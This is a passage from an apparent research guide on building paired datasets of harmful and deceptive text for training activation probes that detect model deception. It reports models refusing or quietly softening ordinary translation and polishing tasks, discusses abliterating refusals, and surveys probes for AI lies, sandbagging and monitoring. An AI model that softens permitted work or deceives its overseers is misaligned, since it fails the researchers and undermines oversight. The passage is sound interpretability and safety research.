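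Chu and colleagues then gave those 184 rewrites and their originals to nine safety-tuned models for tasks such as translation and summarization. For every model, the average number of harmful responses per text differed between rewrites and originals by less than 0.1 out of a possible nine. The rewrites that passed the classifier therefore affected other models much as the originals did. But the classifier gives only a yes or no, so a post could lose half its hostility and still pass.

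In the main experiment, the nine safety-tuned models were asked to polish 1,357 other harmful texts. On average, the classifier flagged only 31.9% of their outputs. The gap between 92% and 31.9% is weaker evidence for switching than its size suggests, because the texts were different, the prompts may have been too, and the lower figure includes refusals. Several of the nine models were also small and old.

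The results for Qwen3, one of the nine, suggest that the task matters as much as the model. For the same texts, the classifier flagged 96% of its translations, 74% of its summaries and 42% of its polished versions. Qwen3 may have refused to polish more often than to translate. Polishing may also have removed crude words that the classifier relies on, as part of an ordinary drift toward formal prose. In the court study, Llama and GPT-OSS also refused translations less often than summaries. A translator has less freedom than an editor to change what a passage contains, so translating a text into another language and back might be a more faithful surface edit than an open request to reword it. Researchers would have to check this, since each translation can introduce errors.

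Chu and colleagues saw models openly soften a text by declining to translate it and offering a "more polite version" instead, which was sometimes still harmful. Filtering out responses that contain refusal phrases would discard these rewrites along with the real refusals.

Chu and colleagues regard faithful rewriting of harmful text as a fault. They note that a translators' code of ethics requires members to refuse material that could harm the public, and they want language models to use similar judgment. If developers follow this advice, ordinary models will become less useful for making these datasets. So far, newer models have not consistently become more restrictive. GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses to an average of 3.2 of the nine tasks per text, compared with 1.9 for the older GPT-4 Turbo.

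A model that is willing to answer a harmful request doesn't always produce harmful content. When Chu and colleagues had an uncensored model write 2,500 answers to harmful questions from scratch, a classifier flagged only 1,357 of them (54%). In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a Llama model complied with more harmful requests after further training on ordinary instructions, but the average toxicity of its answers changed much less.

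An unaltered safety-tuned model may also do well enough. In the court study, one such model, Qwen3 32B, never refused or added a disclaimer, while another, Gemma 4 31B, almost never refused but added disclaimers to 26.5% of its translations. Testing several of these models on the actual texts could therefore be more useful than choosing one because it is reputed to be uncensored.

### Getting a base model to rewrite

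A base model continues text and has not learned to follow instructions. Given "Reword this passage", it might continue with a second exercise, a teacher's comment or the rest of a web page. So the researcher has to write the beginning of a document that would naturally continue with the text they want.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this for character traits. Researchers can tell an instruction-tuned model to act as an evil assistant and then ask it what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet. For the base model, the team described a character in the third person, "Alex operates with intent to cause harm", then added a situation beginning "If Alex found his neighbor's wallet", and the model continued the story. Gemini 2.5 Pro converted the original prompts into this format, so the process still involved a safety-tuned model.

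A judge scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that passed on both scores. The share that expressed the trait generally rose during pretraining. Humor had barely emerged by the end, so a 7-billion-parameter base model may lack the skill to express some concepts.

For rewriting, the document could be a collection of scenes, each printed first in a plain version and then in a colloquial one. After three or four complete pairs, the document would give the plain version of the roof story and end with the heading for the colloquial version. The most likely continuation is a colloquial roof story.

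A base model has to infer the rewriting task from examples. If one of the sample pairs omits what a character knows, the model may copy the omission. It may also add a character, such as an inspector, or continue the scene past its ending, because the examples don't rule out either. A judge that checks only for deceit would accept a rewrite that contains a different lie, so the judge also has to compare each rewrite with its original.

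Character descriptions are also a problem for activation research because they can contain the label, as in "Alex operates with intent to cause harm." Moskvoretskii and colleagues averaged activations over only the generated words, but those activations can still carry information from the description. A researcher who wants to use the rewrites as data can remove the description and run only the finished text through the model under study.

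### Repetition and other side effects

Models that don't refuse can still write poor examples. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *So let's replace this phrase with insult...*, had altered versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Cogito turn neutral or negative sentences into toxic ones. They trained a smaller model on the resulting pairs to detoxify text, and tested it on sentences written by people. Their joint score combines how often the output is non-toxic, how well it keeps the meaning and how fluent it is.

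| Who wrote the toxic sentences | Starting material | Joint score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | ParaDetox | 0.481 | – |
| Altered models | Neutral sentences from ParaDetox | 0.428 to 0.459 | −0.022 to −0.053 |
| Altered models | Negative film reviews | 0.322 to 0.362 | −0.119 to −0.159 |

Every detoxifier trained on the models' text did worse than the one trained on human text. Pletenev and colleagues attribute this to the models' repetitive insults. Qwen3 32B used one swear word 15,413 times, while the most common swear word in the human data appeared 6,080 times.

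The number of different insults doesn't explain the scores very well. The human data contained 390, and Qwen3 32B used 386 when it rewrote film reviews, yet the detoxifier trained on those reviews scored only 0.338. Among the models that started from ParaDetox sentences, Cogito led to the best score with 310 insults, although three of the other four used more. How often each insult appears may matter more than how many different ones there are. The film reviews also differ from the test sentences in subject and style, which probably explains part of their larger drop in score. Pletenev and colleagues add that putting insults into an already negative review often distorts its meaning.

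Adding toxicity to a neutral sentence is harder than preserving it in a toxic one, so a rewriter may do better if it starts from a hateful post. But if the rewriter keeps using a swear word that appears only in the harmful half of each pair, the activation direction would partly track that word. Dozens of these repetitive rewrites could then give a worse direction than a few originals by different people.

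Hui and colleagues had similar trouble when they prompted open models without fine-tuning them. Some models refused, and others wrote blunt, formulaic hate speech. Fine-tuning Mistral on labeled examples made its output more varied. Hui and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the generated text and measured them by F1, a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Fine-tuning on a mixture of subjects raised F1 from 0.534 to 0.835 for sexual content and from 0.608 to 0.672 for hate speech, but lowered it slightly for self-harm, from 0.560 to 0.541. Longer training also led to duplicates and overfitting.

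Suppressing a model's refusals can also change behavior unrelated to refusal. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, compared original and altered versions of a Gemma 4 and a Qwen3 model on 21,600 predictions about whether a stock would rise or fall. None of the models refused the task, so any difference was a side effect. The altered versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. When asked to criticize their own predictions, they wrote more but used words of uncertainty less often, by 26% for Gemma and 63% for Qwen. The vocabulary finding is exploratory because Fafuła settled the word list only after the first runs.

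A bias against words of doubt would matter in a dataset of lies. A rewriter that drops "probably" from "It probably passed inspection" makes the lie stronger. If it drops the word from an honest character's guess, the character ends up asserting something they don't fully believe.

Fafuła also found that the downloaded copy of the altered Gemma model came with an outdated formatting file, which garbled the system prompt. Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it. Anyone using a community copy should inspect the exact text that reaches the model, since garbled instructions can make a model seem bad at rewriting.

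Describing the work accurately to an ordinary model may avoid these problems. In the court study, a one-sentence system prompt identifying the court halved Llama's refusal rate. But Wuhrmann and colleagues tested this on only 500 prompts, half of them chosen because Llama had refused them or added a disclaimer. Stating a research purpose made some other models refuse more, so a small trial should come first.

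### Storing and sharing the texts

Rewriting harmful text faithfully produces more of it. That is no danger with a dozen new versions of the roof story, but a dozen clear versions of instructions for making a weapon could put people at risk. The case for a less restricted rewriter is therefore weakest for dangerous instructions, where it is better to use a design that needs no new harmful text. Some material should be left out entirely, and Chu and colleagues excluded everything related to the sexual abuse of children.

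Open-weight models can run on the researcher's own computers, so the texts never reach an outside company. The researcher should still encrypt the files, limit access to people who need them, and keep them out of public code repositories, where they could end up in another model's training data. An altered model needs the same care as the texts. Wuhrmann and colleagues found that suppressing refusals in Llama made it much more likely to help with harmful requests in general, and somewhat less truthful.

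Controlled release lets other researchers check the work without making the texts available to everyone. Wuhrmann and colleagues share their benchmark only with people who request access, although the rulings behind it are public. *Benign Samples Matter!* (2025) prints models' answers to a set of harmful questions but omits the questions because the dataset's license doesn't allow their publication. A paper that withholds its texts can still describe the rewriter, the prompts and the share of rewrites that failed each check, and print a few mild examples.

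Terms of use apply to the rewriting model as well as to the data. Chu and colleagues' tasks, such as translating or polishing a text, complied with OpenAI's usage policy, but the texts did not. A researcher who plans to send thousands of such texts to a commercial model should first ask the provider for permission and check whether its terms allow the output to be used to train other models. Open models and datasets have conditions too. *Aegis2.0* built its own set of labeling models because a license prevented the use of an existing set.

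## Designs in which no rewriter has to produce the harmful text

Researchers can also build a dataset so that the rewriter handles only harmless text or isn't needed. Each of the four designs below avoids sanitization but adds a new difference between the two halves of a contrastive pair.

### Putting the concept in the instruction

Bajwa and Poesio's deception pairs contain no lies. They cut the last five words from each of 306 true facts, following a design from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. Each pair puts the same unfinished sentence after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive. In a pair about a house's roof, the instruction could describe an honest or a deceptive seller, and the shared fragment could be "The roof of this house was last". A safety-tuned model has no reason to refuse to reword that fragment.

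The researcher takes activations only from the fragment's tokens, because a probe also trained on the instruction's tokens could learn to detect the word "deceptive" and flag an honest article about deceptive advertising. The fragment is identical in both halves, so any difference in its activations comes from the instruction. That difference may reflect an intention to mislead, but it may also reflect the word "deceptive" in the instruction. Putting both words in both instructions ("honest, not deceptive" and "deceptive, not honest") would reduce that problem.

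Rewording the facts adds little useful variety. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports an experiment with 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B that varied the instruction, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' scores, and the facts explained 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. Varying the instructions is therefore a better use of researchers' effort, and they are short enough to write by hand.

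It is less clear whether instructed deceit represents deceit in general. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes on Llama 3.3 70B, in tests that included concealing insider trading and deliberately failing safety evaluations. But on Gemma 2 9B, a probe trained with the same standard instructions scored only 0.374, worse than chance, on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know. Using instructions about lying under pressure raised the score to 0.697, although the researchers picked those instructions after seeing the results.

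Luikham compared the directions for instructed lies and for lies prompted by an incentive. Their cosine similarity was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions. The two directions share a component, but even at 0.52 they are 59 degrees apart.

Probes trained on the incentive lies detected instructed lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.98, while probes trained on instructed lies reached at most 0.89 on the incentive lies. Instructed lies therefore seem easier to detect, and a probe trained only on them will miss some lies that the model was not told to tell.

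The direction from instructed pairs steered fabrication more strongly than the direction from incentive lies. Adding the instructed direction raised the average fabrication score on incentive prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100, while the incentive direction raised it only to 46. For omission, the incentive direction had the stronger effect.

### Freezing the words that carry the concept

A researcher can also use placeholders to hide the words that make a text harmful, and let the rewriter change everything else.

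| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | On Saturday a couple came to see the house. The seller knew that nobody had ever inspected the roof. "It passed inspection," he told them, and led them out to the garden. |
| What the rewriter sees | On Saturday a couple came to see the house. BELIEF "CLAIM," he told them, and led them out to the garden. |
| What it returns | A couple turned up for a viewing that weekend. BELIEF "CLAIM," he said, before taking them outside to look at the garden. |
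| Restored version | A couple turned up for a viewing that weekend. The seller knew that nobody had ever inspected the roof. "It passed inspection," he said, before taking them outside to look at the garden. |

The rewriter never sees the lie, so it can't soften it. A simple text search can confirm that both frozen sentences are back in place. However, the new context can still change their meaning. If the rewriter changes "he told them" to "he joked", the seller may no longer be lying. Showing the rewriter the frozen sentences would prevent some of these mismatches, but it could then refuse or invent an excuse for the seller. The finished texts therefore still need checking.

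For the honest half of the pair, the researcher can keep the claim and change only the seller's belief, as in "The seller knew that an inspector had approved the roof in March." Both halves then contain the same claim, and the researcher reads activations only at that claim's tokens.

AI Liar, a test set Bajwa and Poesio used, works this way. In each of its 27 scenarios, the assistant gives the same answer to the same question twice, and only the background information makes one answer deceptive. Four of their five probes scored above 0.95 on it, and the best reached 0.992. None exceeded 0.706 on the role-play set, where the honest and deceptive answers differ. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the probes did well on AI Liar because their training pairs also differed only in context. A high score on identical answers is therefore weak evidence that a probe will detect lies that are worded differently.

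Freezing the lie also keeps its wording the same in every rewrite. A dozen rewrites of the roof story will all contain "It passed inspection". If the honest halves use a different sentence, the direction will partly reflect that phrase. People can add variety with little work, since ten handwritten versions of the claim, each placed in twelve rewritten settings, make 120 texts.

Software can suggest which words to freeze in abusive text. *SynthDetoxM* (Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues, 2025) used the Perspective API, which scores toxicity and marks the toxic parts of a text, to cut long comments down to their toxic sentences. Such a tool can't find a lie that contains no offensive words, so a person has to mark it.

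The method fails when the intent is spread over a whole passage. For example, a buyer's agent who secretly takes a commission from the owner might book the viewing for a Sunday, when the factory next door is closed, praise the garden, and remark that a survey would only slow things down. An honest agent could do any of these last three things. If the researcher freezes only the sentence about the commission, the rewriter may move the viewing to Monday, when the factory is open, and the deception no longer works. Freezing every relevant detail leaves almost nothing to reword.

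### Pairing human-written harm with model-written harmless text

People have already written a lot of abusive text, and safety-tuned models will generally rewrite it to be harmless. A researcher can therefore use the human text as the harmful half of each pair and have a model write only the harmless half.

Moskovskiy, Pletenev and Panchenko (2024), in *LLMs to Replace Crowdsourcing For Parallel Data Creation?*, did this with 19,744 toxic sentences from ParaDetox. The unaltered Llama 3 8B refused 94 of them when the prompt had no examples and 22 when it had ten. The 70B version refused 27 and 18, respectively. All of these rates are below 0.5%. Im and colleagues found far higher rates on ParaDetox, partly because they also counted added warnings.

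They then trained a small model on the pairs to detoxify text and had three people rate its output. The table gives the joint score for toxicity, meaning and fluency.

| Who wrote the neutral halves | No examples in the prompt | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.437 | 0.629 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.561 | 0.733 |

When given examples, the larger model wrote neutral halves that were more useful than the human-written ones. They also scored higher on automatic evaluation, but only by 0.462 to 0.444.

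The later SynthDetoxM dataset extends the method to German, Spanish, French and Russian, with 16,000 pairs and nine open models writing the neutral halves. Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues report that detoxifiers trained on these pairs beat those trained on human-written pairs, even with only 400 pairs each. The French data had no human-written counterpart for this comparison. Pletenev and colleagues found that models did worse at writing the toxic halves, so it makes sense to use human-written text for those.

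These studies trained detoxifiers, which can learn from any good neutral version. Using the same kind of pairs to find an activation direction raises an extra problem, because the harmful and harmless halves differ in authorship as well as in harm. In *SynthDetoxM*, for example, Qwen 2.5 sometimes inserted Chinese text into its neutral versions, and any that got past the filters would appear only in the harmless half.

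Less visible differences are also easy to find in a model's activations. *RepreGuard* (2025) describes a detector of machine-written text that computes a direction from pairs of human and machine texts, much as a researcher would compute one for harm. The detector reached an average AUROC of 0.949. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the two kinds of text were similar for about the first 20 tokens and then diverged, so the problem may be smaller for single sentences than for long passages. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) describes the differences as subtle but systematic.

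People can also distinguish human text from machine text. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), 19 annotators did so with 87.6% accuracy. The texts differed mainly in concreteness, cultural nuance and diversity. Explaining these differences in the prompt partly closed the gap in just over half of the cases.

The earlier additive model shows how much this could matter. Let a be the direction for machine authorship. The harmful human texts then average b + v and the harmless machine texts b + a, so the measured direction is

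d = v − a

Suppose that a and v are at right angles and both two standard deviations long. With a halfway cut-off, the probe flags half of all harmless human-written texts and misses half of all harmful model-written texts. The perfect direction would make each of these errors only 16% of the time. Testing won't reveal these errors if every test pair also combines a human-written text with a model-written one.

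When people write both halves of each pair, neither half has a machine's style. ParaDetox originally worked this way, and *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) adds annotated pairs in German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Amharic. The halves still differ because the toxic one is a spontaneous comment and the neutral one is somebody's edit of it. To remove this difference too, the same person could edit each comment twice, once keeping the insult and once removing it.

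Templates take less work. In a fixed frame such as "The seller knew that ___. 'It passed inspection,' he told the buyer", the researcher changes only what fills the blank, so the honest and deceptive versions have the same author and nearly the same words. The researcher needs many frames, though, or the result will apply to only one kind of sentence.

The researcher can also measure the authorship difference and correct for it. To do this, the researcher has the same model reword harmless human texts, then subtracts the average activation of the originals from that of the rewrites. In the additive model this difference is a, and adding it to d gives v. The correction assumes that the model's style is the same whether it is rewording a film review or cleaning up an insult.

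Researchers may not need many harmful texts. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) covers probes for spam and dishonesty trained with few positive examples and many more negative ones, up to 1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty. If the finding in its title also holds for other kinds of harm, one person could write the harmful texts by hand, though they would all share that person's writing habits.

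### Eliciting the behavior from the model under study

The model under study can also produce the deception itself. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios from DolusChat, a dataset in which an assistant knows a sensitive fact and a user asks a question. In one scenario, hackers have stolen a hotel's guest data. The assistant reports the breach in the truthful reply and says there have been no security incidents in the deceptive one.

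They built each pair in three steps:

1. Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.3 70B answered the question, usually with an added request to be deceptive when they wanted a deceptive reply. Between 27% and 29% of the deceptive replies came without such a request.
2. GPT-4o mini, which did not see the added request, labeled each reply truthful, deceptive or ambiguous.
3. The researchers discarded refusals, ambiguous replies and unfinished ones, and retried up to ten times until the scenario had a truthful and a deceptive reply.

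About 90% of the scenarios produced a pair. The 70B model refused 0.8% of the time and the 8B model 5.6%. The method avoids sanitization in the strict sense because there is no original text to weaken. If the model tells only mild lies, that mildness is part of its own behavior, and the judge labels what it said. The roughly 10% of scenarios that produced no pair could still bias the dataset if models avoid lying about particular subjects.

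The two halves also differ in length. For the 70B model, deceptive replies averaged 242 tokens and truthful ones 291. For the 8B model, the averages were 222 and 274. Part of the gap probably comes from the deception itself, since leaving out a data breach makes a reply shorter. Researchers can match the lengths, as in FIBS, but that may remove many cases of deception by omission.

Two of the deceptive replies printed from the 8B model also include stage directions, such as a nervous smile or a lowered voice. A probe could learn to recognize these directions instead of the deception, so it would be sensible to delete them or discard the replies.

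Researchers can elicit lies without asking for them, but this makes labeling harder. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings. They asked each question neutrally and took the answer as the model's belief, then asked again under pressure and looked for contradictions. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with full information, about 25% changed. The figure was 46% for one form of flattery, because a model may simply answer differently the second time.

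The pressure to lie is another confound. In many of their settings, the lie follows a threat or a misleading hint and the truthful answer doesn't, so a detector can succeed by recognizing the threat or hint. Hopkins and Khullar's team trained Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, rather than training an activation probe. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie included in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that the detectors learned the surface form of each setting. Hollinsworth and Dombrowski's team largely avoided the problem by pairing both the truthful and the deceptive reply with the same original prompt, leaving out the request to deceive.

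### A model's own text and text from elsewhere

Elicitation is the only one of these designs in which the model under study writes the text. In the others, the model reads text written by people or other models, which it may process differently from its own.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that instruction-tuned models predict the next token more confidently after their own text than after another model's. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size, but it was nearly absent in base models. They also studied how Llama 3.1 70B represents its own uncertainty and its surprise at incoming words. When they replaced the assistant's replies with another model's in the same format, these representations lay in a part of the activation space nearly perpendicular to the one used for the model's own replies. They didn't study deception,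 so a deception direction might transfer better. Some models can also report the substitution. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that a style mismatch makes a model more likely to disown inserted text.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues tested the effect on lie detectors directly. They trained some probes on the existing replies in the DolusChat dataset, most of them written by stronger models, and others on replies elicited from the Llama models. A probe trained on the existing replies wrongly flagged more than half of the 8B model's own truthful replies at strict settings. For the 70B model, a probe trained on the model's own replies also did badly on the existing ones.

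Probes did much better when the training and test texts came from the same source. The best results came from training and testing on the existing replies, perhaps because these were short and clean. Training on text similar to what the probe will be used on therefore seems to matter more than who wrote the text. But when the probe will monitor a model's own output, the similar text is text which that model wrote.

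Probing can still work on text that the probed model did not write. For *AgentDecept*, researchers replayed transcripts of a Gemini agent through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed GLM's activations. The probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 57% of the transcripts with falsification when the cut-off was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 19% when it was set to flag 1%. GLM had not told the lies, so the probe was detecting how a model represents somebody else's falsehood. A dataset of stories about dishonest sellers can also be used to measure this.

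The table matches each design to the concepts and tests it suits.

| Design | Concepts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Concept in the instruction | Deceit, and misaligned intent that one sentence can establish, such as a secret commission | Whether activations differ when the words read are identical |
| Frozen words | Slurs, threats and explicit lies, and dangerous instructions whose decisive step must not spread into new versions | Whether a direction survives a change of setting or register |
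| Human harmful half, model harmless half | Abuse and threats, which people have already written in quantity | Whether a direction found elsewhere still separates harmful from harmless text, once human edits or templates have equalized authorship |
| Elicitation from the model under study | The model's own lies, omissions and sabotage | Whether a probe can monitor that model |
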